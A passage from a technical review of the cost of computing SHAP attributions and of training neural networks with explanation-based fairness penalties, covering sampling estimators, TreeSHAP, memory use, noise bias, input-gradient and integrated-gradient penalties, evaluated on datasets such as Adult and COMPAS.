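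Comparing each person with a counterpart whose protected attribute is flipped, as Germino and colleagues do, increases the computation by half. The counterpart needs its own SHAP values, but half of all coalitions leave out the protected attribute, and in those the two have identical inputs, so the model doesn't have to be evaluated again. Tuning multiplies the computation further. Germino and colleagues' grid has 162 combinations of settings, which would take about four and a half years at ten days each.

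SHAP is still fast enough for checking a finished model. GPF_FAE computes attributions once for each of 200 people, while training on Adult for 300 epochs would mean computing a person's attributions 11.7 million times.

### Enumeration, permutations and regression

Exact enumeration scores each coalition once and reuses the scores for all features, so it scores $2^d$ coalitions for $d$ features. According to its documentation, the SHAP package's exact explainer works well when fewer than about 15 features differ from the baseline. A feature that has the same value for the person and the baseline row has a Shapley value of zero and can be left out, so someone who matches the baseline on four of Adult's 14 features has 1,024 coalitions to score instead of 16,384. The explainer also orders the coalitions so that as few features as possible change from one to the next, which lets it skip evaluations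 when the input stays the same.

Permutation sampling averages each feature's contribution over a few random orders instead of all of them. One order takes $d+1$ evaluations and gives one estimate for every feature. The package then runs through the same order backwards. In the earlier example $f=x_1x_2$, the two passes cover both possible orders, so their average gives each feature its correct value of ½. One pair of passes is exact for any model whose features interact at most two at a time. The default in the SHAP documentation is ten pairs, which for Adult means $10\times2\times(14+1)=300$ coalitions, each scored on all the baseline rows. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* page lists this method, not KernelSHAP, as the package's default for tabular data when the model's structure is unknown.

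KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It looks for one number per feature such that, for any coalition, the numbers of its members add up as closely as possible to the change in score from the baseline. The numbers for all the features together must add up to the full change. In the version that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, set out, a coalition of size $\ell$ has the weight

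$$w_\ell=\frac{1}{\ell\,(d-\ell)\binom{d}{\ell}}.$$

With these weights and all the coalitions, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. For $x_1x_2$, the two one-feature coalitions both score 0 and have equal weight, so the regression minimises $\phi_1^2+\phi_2^2$ subject to $\phi_1+\phi_2=1$, which again gives ½ each. Small and large coalitions get the most weight because they isolate individual features best. With 14 features, a coalition of one has 924 times the weight of a coalition of seven.

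Solving the regression takes on the order of $md^2$ steps for $m$ sampled coalitions and $d$ features, on top of the model evaluations. The sample doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of features. For scores of bounded size, *Adalina* (2026) proves that an unbiased version of KernelSHAP reaches a total error of $\varepsilon$, with high probability, using on the order of $d\log d/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations. Going from 14 features to 28 multiplies the number of coalitions to enumerate by 16,384, but this bound by only about 2.5. Halving the error, however, takes four times as many evaluations.

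### Trees are fast to explain

TreeSHAP uses the structure of a decision tree to avoid listing every coalition. When it reaches a question about an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the shares of training data that went each way. The score at a leaf depends only on the features along the path to it, so the algorithm can keep running totals by coalition size as it descends. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) gives the running time as order $MTLD^2$ for $M$ people and $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. The paper's small Adult model has 10 trees with about 40 leaves and a depth of 6, so $TLD^2$ is about 14,000 steps per person, ignoring constant factors. Enumeration would need up to 60 yes-or-no questions for each of 16,384 coalitions, or almost a million per person.

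Wettenstein and colleagues rewrite the sum over coalitions as an integral and evaluate it at eight fixed points, which in practice removes the dependence on tree depth. On 12 benchmark models, their program ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as TreeSHAP's counterpart on graphics processors. The developers of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, have merged the version for ordinary processors. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a further average speedup of 5.46 times on a graphics processor.

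A separate version of TreeSHAP fills in unknown features from explicit baseline rows, as the explainers above do. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) describes how part of the computation in the SHAP package grows with the number of people times the number of baseline rows, while in newer algorithms it grows with the sum of the two. For Adult with 100 baseline rows, that replaces 3.9 million combinations with about 39,000 terms.

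Unfortunately, gradient descent can't train the structure of a tree. One could fit a tree model to the neural network and explain the tree model instead, and Wettenstein and colleagues list several papers that explain complex models this way. But the attributions would describe the tree model rather than the network, and the fitted tree would break the chain of derivatives back to the network.

### Why there is no general shortcut for networks

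Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm can compute exact SHAP values quickly for all neural networks, as TreeSHAP does for tree models. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, classify how hard exact SHAP values are to compute for different types of model. For linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem when the explainer fills in unknown features from baseline data. For neural networks, the problem is NP-hard or worse, even with a single baseline. An algorithm that solved every case of an NP-hard problem quickly could also be used to solve a large class of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

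The table in their paper shows that exact SHAP is hard to compute for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote, although it is easy for ensembles that output a score. Exact SHAP is also hard for a single tree if the explainer uses Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which takes the expected prediction given the known features, with data from a finite sample. The usual simplification, which treats the unknown features as independent of the known ones, therefore makes the calculation tractable.

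In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) examine what makes exact SHAP hard to compute for binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals can only be −1 or 1. The computation takes polynomial time if the network's width is fixed but remains hard if only its depth is fixed, so making the network shallow isn't enough. They also show that parallel processors can compute exact SHAP very quickly for tensor trains, a more restricted kind of model built from a chain of small arrays.

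These theorems concern worst cases as models grow. One can still enumerate 16,384 coalitions, estimate the values by sampling, or choose an architecture whose Shapley values have a closed form.

### The estimators of 2025 and 2026

Recent estimators need fewer evaluations for the same accuracy. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions by first picking a size, with about equal probability for each, and then picking a random coalition of that size. *RelShap* (2026) explains that this stops very small and very large coalitions from dominating the sample. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that the theory of its leading error term applies with on the order of $d\log^2d$ samples, compared with $d\log^4d$ for KernelSHAP.

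Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine sampling with a helper model $h$. They fit $h$ to the scores of some sampled coalitions, compute its Shapley values exactly, and use other sampled coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of whatever $h$ missed:

$$\tilde\phi_i=\phi_i(h)+\widehat{\phi_i(v-h)}.$$

This works because the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of the functions' Shapley values. If $h$ fits well, the second term is small and so is its sampling error. The helper is a linear model in Linear MSR and a set of boosted trees in Tree MSR. The table shows the average squared error relative to the size of the true values, multiplied by 1,000, with 40 evaluations per feature. The Adult column is for a neural network with one baseline row.

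| Estimator | Adult | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 4.26 | 1.48 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.57 | 0.88 |
| Linear MSR | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Tree MSR | 0.02 | 0.14 |

On average, Tree MSR has 11 times less error than permutation sampling, 6.5 times less than KernelSHAP and 3.4 times less than Leverage SHAP. On Adult, it has 90 times less error than KernelSHAP. Since KernelSHAP's squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, it would need about 6.5 times as many evaluations to match Tree MSR's average error.

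Fumagalli and colleagues base OddSHAP on their proof that Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the scores, $\tfrac12[v(S)-v(S^c)]$, where $S^c$ contains the features that are not in $S$. The even part, $\tfrac12[v(S)+v(S^c)]$, has Shapley values of zero. In $x_1x_2$, for example, the even part is ½ for the empty and full coalitions and 0 for the other two, so a feature adds −½ if it comes first and +½ if it comes second, which average to zero. This explains why it helps to sample each coalition together with its complement, a common practice whose benefit had no general explanation before. OddSHAP fits boosted trees to find the most important odd interactions and includes them in the regression. With 10,000 evaluations, its error was 6 to 62 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on the models in that comparison.

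The gains are smaller with 14 features, the number in Adult. In a test with 1,440 evaluations of a language model on 14 input words, Leverage SHAP's error was 1.7 times OddSHAP's, and the tree-based method of Witter and colleagues did slightly better than OddSHAP. A budget of 10,000 evaluations makes little sense with 14 features, because it is 61 per cent of full enumeration.

These estimators are also better suited to models that are slow to run than to the small networks used in most fairness experiments. The standard version of Tree MSR fits ten tree models for each explanation. Explaining the predictions for everyone in Adult in each of 300 epochs would take 117 million fits, or almost two weeks if each fit took a hundredth of a second. Witter and colleagues also offer a version that fits only one model per explanation. With trees, it ran 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast as the standard version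 but had more error in most comparisons.

During training, backpropagation treats the trees in $h$ as constants, so the gradient of $\tilde\phi_i$ with respect to the network's parameters comes only from the sampled correction. This gradient is still correct on average, but it is as noisy as it would be without the helper model, so the accuracy in the table doesn't carry over to it. OddSHAP is less affected when it has enough evaluations to run its final regression, because once it has chosen the interactions, its estimate is a linear function of the network's scores, as in KernelSHAP.

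### Memory

To compute a gradient, training software stores the intermediate results of each forward pass until the backward pass has used them. A hidden layer of 32 nodes, at 4 bytes each, takes 128 bytes per evaluation. Ordinary training on all of Adult at once therefore needs 5 megabytes. A SHAP penalty over all coalitions needs 82 gigabytes with one baseline row, and KernelSHAP with 100 baseline rows needs about a terabyte, twice the memory of Wang and colleagues' server.

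Smaller batches help. With 128 people at a time, KernelSHAP's hidden values take up 3.4 gigabytes. A second option is to trade memory for time, using the fact that attributions are linear in the coalition scores. A first pass computes the attributions without storing anything else. This shows which member of each pair has the larger attribution for each feature, and hence the sign $s_i$ with which feature $i$ enters the gradient of the $\ell_1$ distance. For each person, the software can then work out one constant $c_S$ per coalition such that

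$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_i s_i\phi_i=\sum_S c_S\,\frac{\partial v(S)}{\partial\theta}.$$

A second pass goes through the coalitions in pieces of any convenient size, adds up their gradients, and discards each piece. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the extra pass adds about a third to the computing time. This keeps memory use manageable but does not reduce the number of evaluations.

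### Why stored attributions don't work

Reusing stored SHAP values, computed once or every ten epochs, would save computation, but the penalty would then have no effect on training. The training program treats stored values as constants, just as it does attributions calculated outside it.

Storing only the signs $s_i$ looks more promising, since they change less often than the attributions. But the derivatives $\partial v(S)/\partial\theta$ still have to come from the current network, so this saves at most the first of the two passes. Old signs can also be wrong. In the loan example, the disparity is $2|g|$. If $g$ starts at 1 and each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient, $g$ falls by 0.2 per step and reaches zero after five steps. If the signs are recomputed only every ten steps, $g$ continues to −1, where the disparity is 2 again but in the other direction. The next ten steps take it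 back to 1, and the cycle repeats.

Stored SHAP values work for methods that don't need gradients from them, such as FairSHAP, which uses them to decide how to edit the training data. A penalty can also safely reuse anything that doesn't depend on the model's parameters, including the matched pairs, the baseline rows and the list of coalitions.

### Sampling noise looks like unfairness

The other obvious way to reduce computation is to use very few samples. Gradient descent tolerates noise well as long as the errors average out. Permutation sampling's estimates are unbiased (correct on average), but the penalty takes the absolute value or the square of a difference, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel.

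Suppose that a man and a woman have exactly the same true attributions for all 14 features, and that each estimated attribution has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt2=0.071$. The average absolute value of a normal error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so the expected $\ell_1$ penalty is

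$$14\times\sqrt{2/\pi}\times0.071\approx0.79.$$

A perfectly fair model therefore has a penalty of 0.79. For comparison, the bar exam model that Germino and colleagues presented as an example of unfair reasoning had an explanation difference of 0.43, though on different data and with a different explainer. The noise also makes improvements harder to detect. If the true difference were 0.05 for every feature, or 0.70 in total, the expected penalty would be 0.98, so removing all of that unfairness would lower the penalty by only 0.19.

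This bias affects training because it depends on the model, whereas a constant bias would have a derivative of zero. When the true difference is zero, the penalty is 15.8 times the standard deviation of the error, so gradient descent can lower it by making the attributions easier to estimate. It can do this by shrinking all the scores towards each other or by removing interactions between features. In an additive model, a feature contributes the same amount in every order, so permutation sampling has no error. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, points out that KernelSHAP's estimate is also exact for an additive model once the sample contains enough different coalitions. The penalty would then push the network towards simplicity, whether or not its reasoning became fairer.

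Taking more samples reduces the bias slowly, because the error falls with the square root of the sample size. Cutting the bias from 0.79 to 0.079 takes 100 times as many evaluations. Using the same coalitions and baseline rows for both people takes less computation, because their errors are then similar and partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls to 0.25. Sharing them removes the bias entirely for flipped counterparts if the network ignores the protected attribute, because both versions of the person then get the same score in every coalition and their errors are identical. Matched pairs of real people differ in other features too, so some bias remains.

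For squared penalties there is a proper remedy. Let $\hat\Delta$ be an unbiased estimate of the true difference $\Delta$ for one feature. Its square is too large on average by exactly its variance:

$$\mathbb E[\hat\Delta^2]=\Delta^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta).$$

In the example this adds 0.005 per feature, or 0.07 in total. Now make two estimates from separate random samples and multiply them. Because their errors are independent,

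$$\mathbb E[\hat\Delta_1\hat\Delta_2]=\mathbb E[\hat\Delta_1]\,\mathbb E[\hat\Delta_2]=\Delta^2.$$

The gradient, $\hat\Delta_1\,\partial\hat\Delta_2/\partial\theta+\hat\Delta_2\,\partial\hat\Delta_1/\partial\theta$, is also correct on average if the sampling doesn't depend on the parameters. If the two estimates split the original budget, each has twice the variance. The total penalty for the fair model then averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.037, compared with an average of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.026 for the ordinary square (assuming errors are independent across features). Individual penalty values can be negative, but this does no harm.

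The remedy requires estimates with little bias. Regression-based estimates such as KernelSHAP's are slightly biased, but Witter and colleagues' standard versions are unbiased because they fit the helper model on one set of samples and correct it on another. KernelSHAP's bias may be small enough in practice. In tests that included census, bank and credit data, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found a bias close to zero with 256 samples and attributed most of the error to variance. Another option is to estimate the variance and subtract it from the square. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) develops variance estimates for a version of KernelSHAP.

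No such product works for the $\ell_1$ distance. With normally distributed errors, the average of any formula applied to the estimates changes smoothly as the true difference passes through zero, so it cannot match the absolute value, which has a kink there. Switching to the squared distance avoids this problem but gives large differences more weight. For example, four differences of 0.1 give the same $\ell_1$ distance as one of 0.4, but only a quarter of the squared distance.

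With the bias gone, very rough estimates become usable. A single pair of permutation passes with one randomly drawn baseline row takes 30 evaluations, so two independent estimates take 60. By the same scaling as before, training on Adult with two such estimates would take a little over four minutes instead of ten days. The gradients would be noisy, and only an experiment could show whether averaging over many people and epochs compensates for the noise. Wang and colleagues instead used input gradients, with which training on Adult took 8.62 seconds, while Germino and colleagues trained FastSHAP, a network that outputs approximate SHAP values, alongside the model on growing subsamples of the data.

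## Can input gradients stand in for SHAP?

Wang and colleagues train on input gradients and use SHAP only to evaluate the finished model. This substitution could fail because two people can have the same input gradients but very different Shapley values.

### The training method

The procedure begins with one round of matching (step 1) and then repeats steps 2 to 5 for 300 epochs:

1. Pair every person in the training data with the most similar person in the other group.
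2. Compute the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability.
3. Compute the input gradients for both members of every pair.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two gradients across all features, and average over the pairs.
5. Multiply this average by 0.5, add it to the cross-entropy, and update the parameters with Adam, a common form of gradient descent.

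The loss is therefore

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\|\nabla_x f_\theta(x_i)-\nabla_x f_\theta(\tilde x_i)\bigr\|_1,\qquad \lambda=0.5,$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the partner of $x_i$ and $\nabla_x f_\theta$ is the list of slopes, one per feature. The matching runs in both directions, so all 39,073 people in the Adult training set have a partner, and some people serve as partner to many others.

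Wang and colleagues first turn each category into a whole number and then standardise every feature. The numbering makes some matches arbitrary, because occupation 3 counts as closer to occupation 4 than to occupation 12. Standardising matters for the penalty because an input gradient depends on the feature's units. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes its input gradient 1,000 times as large but leaves its Shapley value unchanged. With standardised features, every input gradient is a change in output per standard deviation. The weight is 0.5 for every dataset, but the sum in step 4 runs over 4 to 36 features, depending on the dataset, so the penalty may be stronger on some datasets than on others.

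### Double backpropagation

To train on this loss, the software first differentiates the network's output with respect to the inputs, which gives the attributions. It then differentiates the penalty, which contains those attributions, with respect to the parameters. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this method, called double backpropagation, in the early 1990s to help networks generalise to new data.

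A network with one feature and one weight, $p=\sigma(\theta x)$, shows both steps. Its input gradient is $\theta\,\sigma'(\theta x)$, and the derivative of that with respect to the weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\right)=\sigma'(\theta x)+\theta x\,\sigma''(\theta x).$$

At $\theta=x=1$, the input gradient is 0.197 and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 0.106. Raising $\theta$ to 1.1 should therefore bring the input gradient to about 0.207, and recomputing it gives 0.206.

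The Adult network has 14 inputs and 513 parameters, so each person has about 7,200 of these mixed derivatives. The software doesn't have to list them, because the penalty is a single number and one more backward pass through the whole calculation gives its derivative with respect to every parameter. The software must record the first backward pass as well as the forward pass to do this.

A penalised training step takes roughly twice as much work as an ordinary one. If a forward pass takes one unit of work, and differentiating a calculation takes twice as much work as the calculation itself, an ordinary step takes three units. A penalised step takes about six: one for the forward pass, about one to compute the input gradients, and four to differentiate both calculations. This assumes that the program computes each person's gradient once and reuses it in every pair. A penalised step also has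 to store the intermediate results of two passes, which roughly doubles the memory.

The measured times agree with this count. Training took 4.16 seconds on average without the penalty and 8.60 seconds with it, and the ratio was between 1.8 and 2.2 on every dataset.

### Results on seven datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six real datasets and a synthetic one. They resampled three of the real datasets (Bank, Default and KDD) to make them less fair. Each network had one hidden layer of 32 nodes (64 for KDD), and they trained it ten times with different random seeds. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the network trained on cross-entropy alone, and the second is for the same network trained with the penalty. GPF_FAE is the p-value based on SHAP, so higher is fairer.

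| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | GPF_FAE | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.1 → 84.0 | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 |
| Bank (resampled) | 86.2 → 83.0 | 0.002 → 0.993 | 0.150 → 0.069 |
| COMPAS | 68.1 → 68.3 | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 |
| Default (resampled) | 79.7 → 79.5 | 0.000 → 0.938 | 0.126 → 0.058 |
| KDD (resampled) | 94.0 → 92.8 | 0.000 → 0.952 | 0.104 → 0.026 |
| LSAT | 89.9 → 89.5 | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 |
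| Synthetic | 88.6 → 87.2 | 0.049 → 1.000 | 0.336 → 0.222 |
| Mean | 84.4 → 83.5 | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 |

GPF_FAE rose on every dataset, although training never used SHAP. In plots, the SHAP values for the protected attribute shrink to almost zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 percentage points, with the largest drop, 3.2 points, on Bank.

Outcomes became more equal on six of the seven datasets but slightly less equal on COMPAS. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to bias in the data. This is plausible for COMPAS, because a COMPAS model in their earlier paper had a gap of 0.182 even though it used only three features, all weakly correlated with race.

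The explanation results were weakest on Adult. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the weight for that dataset from 0.5 to 3.0, which increased GPF_FAE from 0.747 to 0.887 and cut the outcome gap from 0.154 to 0.055. On LSAT, a weight of 2.0 brought GPF_FAE to 0.884 and the outcome gap to 0.004. They don't report accuracy for these models, so the gains are hard to judge. A network that predicted that almost everyone would pass the bar exam would also have a tiny gap.

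Adult may be difficult because of its "relationship" feature, which has values such as "husband" and "wife". In their earlier paper, Wang and colleagues found that relationship and sex were the only two features whose SHAP values differed significantly between men and women in every run. A husband and his closest female match will usually have different values for relationship. Their SHAP values for it can then differ even if the network has the same slope for both, and in that case there is little gradient difference to penalize.

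The experiments don't include the simplest alternative, leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs. The penalty's most visible effect was to remove that attribute's influence, so it would be useful to know how much of the improvement in GPF_FAE a network without that attribute would achieve.

Wang and colleagues also ran the method with a slightly negative weight, so that training increased the differences between input gradients. A weight of −0.02 lowered GPF_FAE from 0.619 to 0.039 on COMPAS and from 0.422 to 0.000 on LSAT. They then removed information about the protected attribute from the six real datasets and assigned everyone to one of two groups at random. With a weight of −0.10, GPF_FAE was at most 0.013, and the gaps in positive predictions between the random groups ranged from 0.206 to 0.466. So in these networks, increasing the differences between input gradients reliably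 increases the differences between SHAP values. Reducing the gradient differences is a less reliable way to reduce SHAP differences, because equal gradients don't imply equal SHAP values.

### A linear score with no penalty

Take a credit model whose logit (the score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability) is

$$z=2\cdot\text{income}+1.5\cdot\text{sex},$$

with sex coded as 1 for men and 0 for women. Income is standardised, and a man and a woman both have an income of −0.25, a little below average.

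| | Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.354 |
| Logit gradient (income, sex) | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | 0 in ℓ1 |
| Probability gradient (income, sex) | (0.393, 0.295) | (0.470, 0.353) | 0.134 in ℓ1 |
| SHAP value of sex, for the logit | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

The SHAP row uses a baseline with equal numbers of men and women. Another baseline would shift both values but leave the difference between them at 1.5. The model approves the man and rejects the woman only because of sex, yet a penalty on differences in logit gradients is zero. It would still be zero if the weight on sex were 15, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere.

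A man and a woman who differ only in sex have the same logit gradients at every income if and only if being a man adds a fixed amount to the logit. A penalty on these gradients therefore detects when a feature counts more for one group than for the other, but it doesn't detect a fixed bonus. It would work on the earlier loan example, in which debt counts more against women. A penalty on outcomes can detect a fixed bonus, because the bonus raises men's average score, but Wang and colleagues' loss has no outcome term.

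In the paper that introduced GPF_FAE, Wang and colleagues show that two gradient-based attributions other than plain input gradients can replace SHAP. These are integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each input gradient by the feature's value. They calculated GPF_FAE with SHAP and with each alternative, using logistic regressions with 50 different weights on the protected attribute. The three versions had correlations close to 1 on all nine datasets, and the average time per evaluation fell from 84.71 seconds with SHAP to 0.24 seconds with gradient × input and 0.25 with integrated gradients.

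This agreement is expected if the explainer treats the features as independent and explains the logit of a logistic regression. A feature's SHAP value is then its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Standardised features have an average of zero, so gradient × input gives the same number, as do integrated gradients with the average person as the baseline. Plain input gradients of the logit would fail the test because they are identical for everyone, so GPF_FAE would equal 1 however large the weight on sex.

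One could train on gradient × input instead. In the credit example, it gives sex an attribution of 1.5 for the man and 0 for the woman, the same difference as SHAP. But if partners differ in other features, the penalty can rise even when the model ignores sex. For example, if the man's income is 1.0 and his partner's is 0.8, their attributions for income are 2.0 and 1.6, and this difference adds to the penalty. Plain gradients avoid this problem in a linear model, which helps when the data contain few close matches.

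### Logits and probabilities

Differentiating the probability instead of the logit makes the method much more useful for a fixed bonus. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ depends on the score, so two people with the same logit slopes but different scores usually have different probability gradients, which explains the 0.134 in the table.

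However, the factor is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. If both applicants have an income of −0.375, their logits are 0.75 and −0.75 and their probabilities are 0.68 and 0.32. Their probability gradients are then identical, even though the model approves the man and rejects the woman. This is mainly a problem for isolated pairs, because in a linear model that uses income, the gradients match at only one income level for a given nonzero bonus. Across people with a range of incomes, the average penalty is therefore zero only when the bonus is zero.

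Extreme scores are a second way to avoid the penalty. If both weights in the credit model are multiplied by 20, to 40 and 30, the man's probability at an income of −0.25 is almost exactly 1 and the woman's is about 0.00005. Yet the distance between their probability gradients falls from 0.134 to 0.003. Cross-entropy limits this because it heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, but it would offer less protection on data that the network can classify almost perfectly.

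Wang and colleagues don't specify which output they differentiate. Their synthetic dataset contains a clue. They generate the label first, and then draw the protected attribute and the two useful features independently of each other given that label. The protected attribute has the value 1 for 65 per cent of people with a positive label and 35 per cent of people with a negative one. By Bayes' rule, the best possible logit therefore has a separate term for it,

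$$z=q(x_1,x_2)+1.24\,x_s,$$

where $q$ is some function of the other two features and 1.24 is $2\ln(0.65/0.35)$. This is a fixed bonus, which a penalty on logit gradients would have no reason to remove. But after training with the penalty, GPF_FAE was 1.000 and the SHAP values for $x_s$ were close to zero, which suggests that the penalty acted on probabilities. It doesn't prove it, because a small network may not keep the bonus separate from the rest of its calculation, and a penalty on logit gradients could then shrink it too. Anyone reusing the method should differentiate the probability or add an outcome term.

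### On/off switches in ReLU networks

Wang and colleagues' networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0,u)$, which passes on a positive signal and replaces a negative one with zero. With one hidden layer, the logit and its input gradient are

$$z=c+\sum_j v_j\max(0,u_j),\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j v_j\,w_{ji}\,\mathbf 1[u_j>0],\qquad u_j=b_j+\sum_i w_{ji}x_i.$$

The weights $v_j$ and $w_{ji}$ multiply each other in the input gradient, so the penalty has a derivative with respect to them. The indicator stays at 0 or 1 under small changes in the parameters, so it passes no gradient. Because the bias $b_j$ appears only inside the indicator, a penalty on logit gradients never changes it directly.

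Suppose the whole network is one unit, $z=\max(0,\ \text{income}+\text{sex}-1.2)$, where sex is 1 for the man and 0 for the woman, and both have an income of 1. The sum inside the max is 0.8 for the man, so the unit is on and his gradient is (1, 1). It is −0.2 for the woman, so the unit is off and her gradient is (0, 0). The ℓ1 distance between the gradients is 2. Gradient descent on this penalty lowers the weights on income and sex at the same rate. When both reach 0.6, the unit switches off for the man too, and the distance jumps from 1.2 to 0. The penalty's gradient with respect to the weights does not reflect this jump.

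Raising the bias from −1.2 to −0.9 would also bring the penalty to zero, because it would switch on the woman's unit and make both gradients (1, 1). But the logits would be 1.1 and 0.1, so the gap between them would grow from 0.8 to 1.0. The model would have replaced a difference in slopes with a larger fixed bonus. The missing gradient helps here because it keeps training from taking this route.

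Smooth activations provide the missing gradient. The softplus function, $\frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta u})$, looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and its slope, $\sigma(\beta u)$, rises gradually from 0 to 1. With $\beta=5$, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the bias is −1.8 in this example, so gradient descent raises the bias and moves towards the fixed bonus. With $\beta=50$, the curve is so close to a ReLU that the derivative is only −0.005. Smoothness makes the penalty easier to minimise, but the model that minimises it can still be unfair.

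Differentiating the probability also helps here. The factor $p(1-p)$ depends on every parameter that affects the score, including the biases of units that are on. Those biases therefore get some gradient even in a ReLU network, though still none through the units' switching on or off.

### Gradient penalties before 2025

Fairness researchers had used double differentiation before, but not always on input features. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *FAIRER*, compare how two groups depend on the network's internal parameters. They measure a parameter's importance to a group by how much the group's loss would change if they deleted it. Deleting every parameter in turn would take far too long during training, so they approximate the importance of parameter $w_k$ for group $a$ as

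$$\hat c_k^{\,a}=(g_k^a\,w_k)^2,$$

where $g_k^a$ is the derivative of that group's loss with respect to $w_k$. Within each layer, they compare the two groups' lists of importances by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. The training loss combines the usual classification loss with an outcome penalty and a term that favours high similarity. They call this decision-rationale alignment. Since $g_k^a$ is already a derivative, training on it requires second derivatives, which Li and colleagues list as a drawback.

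An outcome penalty alone aligned the groups to some extent. In a three-layer network trained on Adult, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.6 reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.160 to 0.010, and the difference in importance between the groups, measured by deleting parameters, from 0.624 to 0.039. But in a network with 200 nodes per hidden layer, the cosine similarities of the three layers added up to only 1.8 out of 3 without the alignment term, while networks with 50 or fewer nodes per layer reached 3. Adding the term brought the large network to 3. On Adult, the method's demographic parity gap was 41.6 per cent smaller than that of the next-best method at about the same precision. On a credit dataset with only 500 training samples, a data augmentation method had a smaller gap.

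Li and colleagues evaluate the method by outcomes and precision, so their results don't show whether the groups' feature attributions became more alike. Parameters don't correspond to features such as income or debt, so equal parameter importances wouldn't show that debt counts equally for men and women. Without the outcome penalty, alignment improved outcome fairness only slightly.

Yang and Howe (2024), in *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, trained on feature attributions a year before Wang and colleagues. They measure the average explanation for a protected group. Their loss term, GroupWise Attribution Divergence, penalises differences in explanations between groups and tended to preserve accuracy. Penalising unfair outcomes usually reduced this term too, although their theory doesn't guarantee it, and using both penalties brought further improvements.

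## Do integrated gradients make a better penalty?

A penalty on plain input gradients can overlook a fixed bonus for one group. Integrated gradients measure changes in the score itself, so they can detect such a bonus, but they take more computation and depend on the choice of baseline. Popoola and Sheppard published two integrated-gradients penalties in 2026 that handle the baseline in conflicting ways.

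### What the path average adds

In the credit model of the previous section, $z=2\cdot\text{income}+1.5\cdot\text{sex}$, a man and a woman with the same income have identical logit gradients, although he scores 1.5 higher. Suppose both incomes are −0.25 and the baseline for integrated gradients has an income of 0 and a sex of 0.5. Income then has an attribution of −0.5 for both people, while sex has 0.75 for the man and −0.75 for the woman. The ℓ1 distance between the explanations is 1.5, which equals the gap in their scores.

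Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For two people $x$ and $\tilde x$ explained against the same baseline $b$, it follows that

$$|f(x)-f(\tilde x)|\le\bigl\|\mathrm{IG}(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x;b)\bigr\|_1 .$$

If training brings the right-hand side to zero, the two scores must be equal. Input gradients do not guarantee this. With integrated gradients, the guarantee requires a shared baseline and unscaled attributions, but both of Popoola and Sheppard's penalties rescale the attributions.

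Integrated gradients have the same drawback as gradient × input: poor matches raise the penalty even when the model applies one linear rule to everyone.

### What T steps cost

Software approximates the path average by computing the input gradient at $T$ points along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x;b)\approx(x-b)\odot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x f_\theta\Bigl(b+\tfrac tT(x-b)\Bigr),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5 per cent, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in score.

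The flat function from the first section, $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, shows how the error shrinks as the number of steps grows. At $x=2$ with a baseline of 0, the correct attribution is 1. If the software sets the slope at the corner to zero, the sum gives 0.75 with 8 steps, 0.88 with 16 and 0.94 with 32. Placing each point in the middle of its step instead of at the end would give exactly 1 in all three cases.

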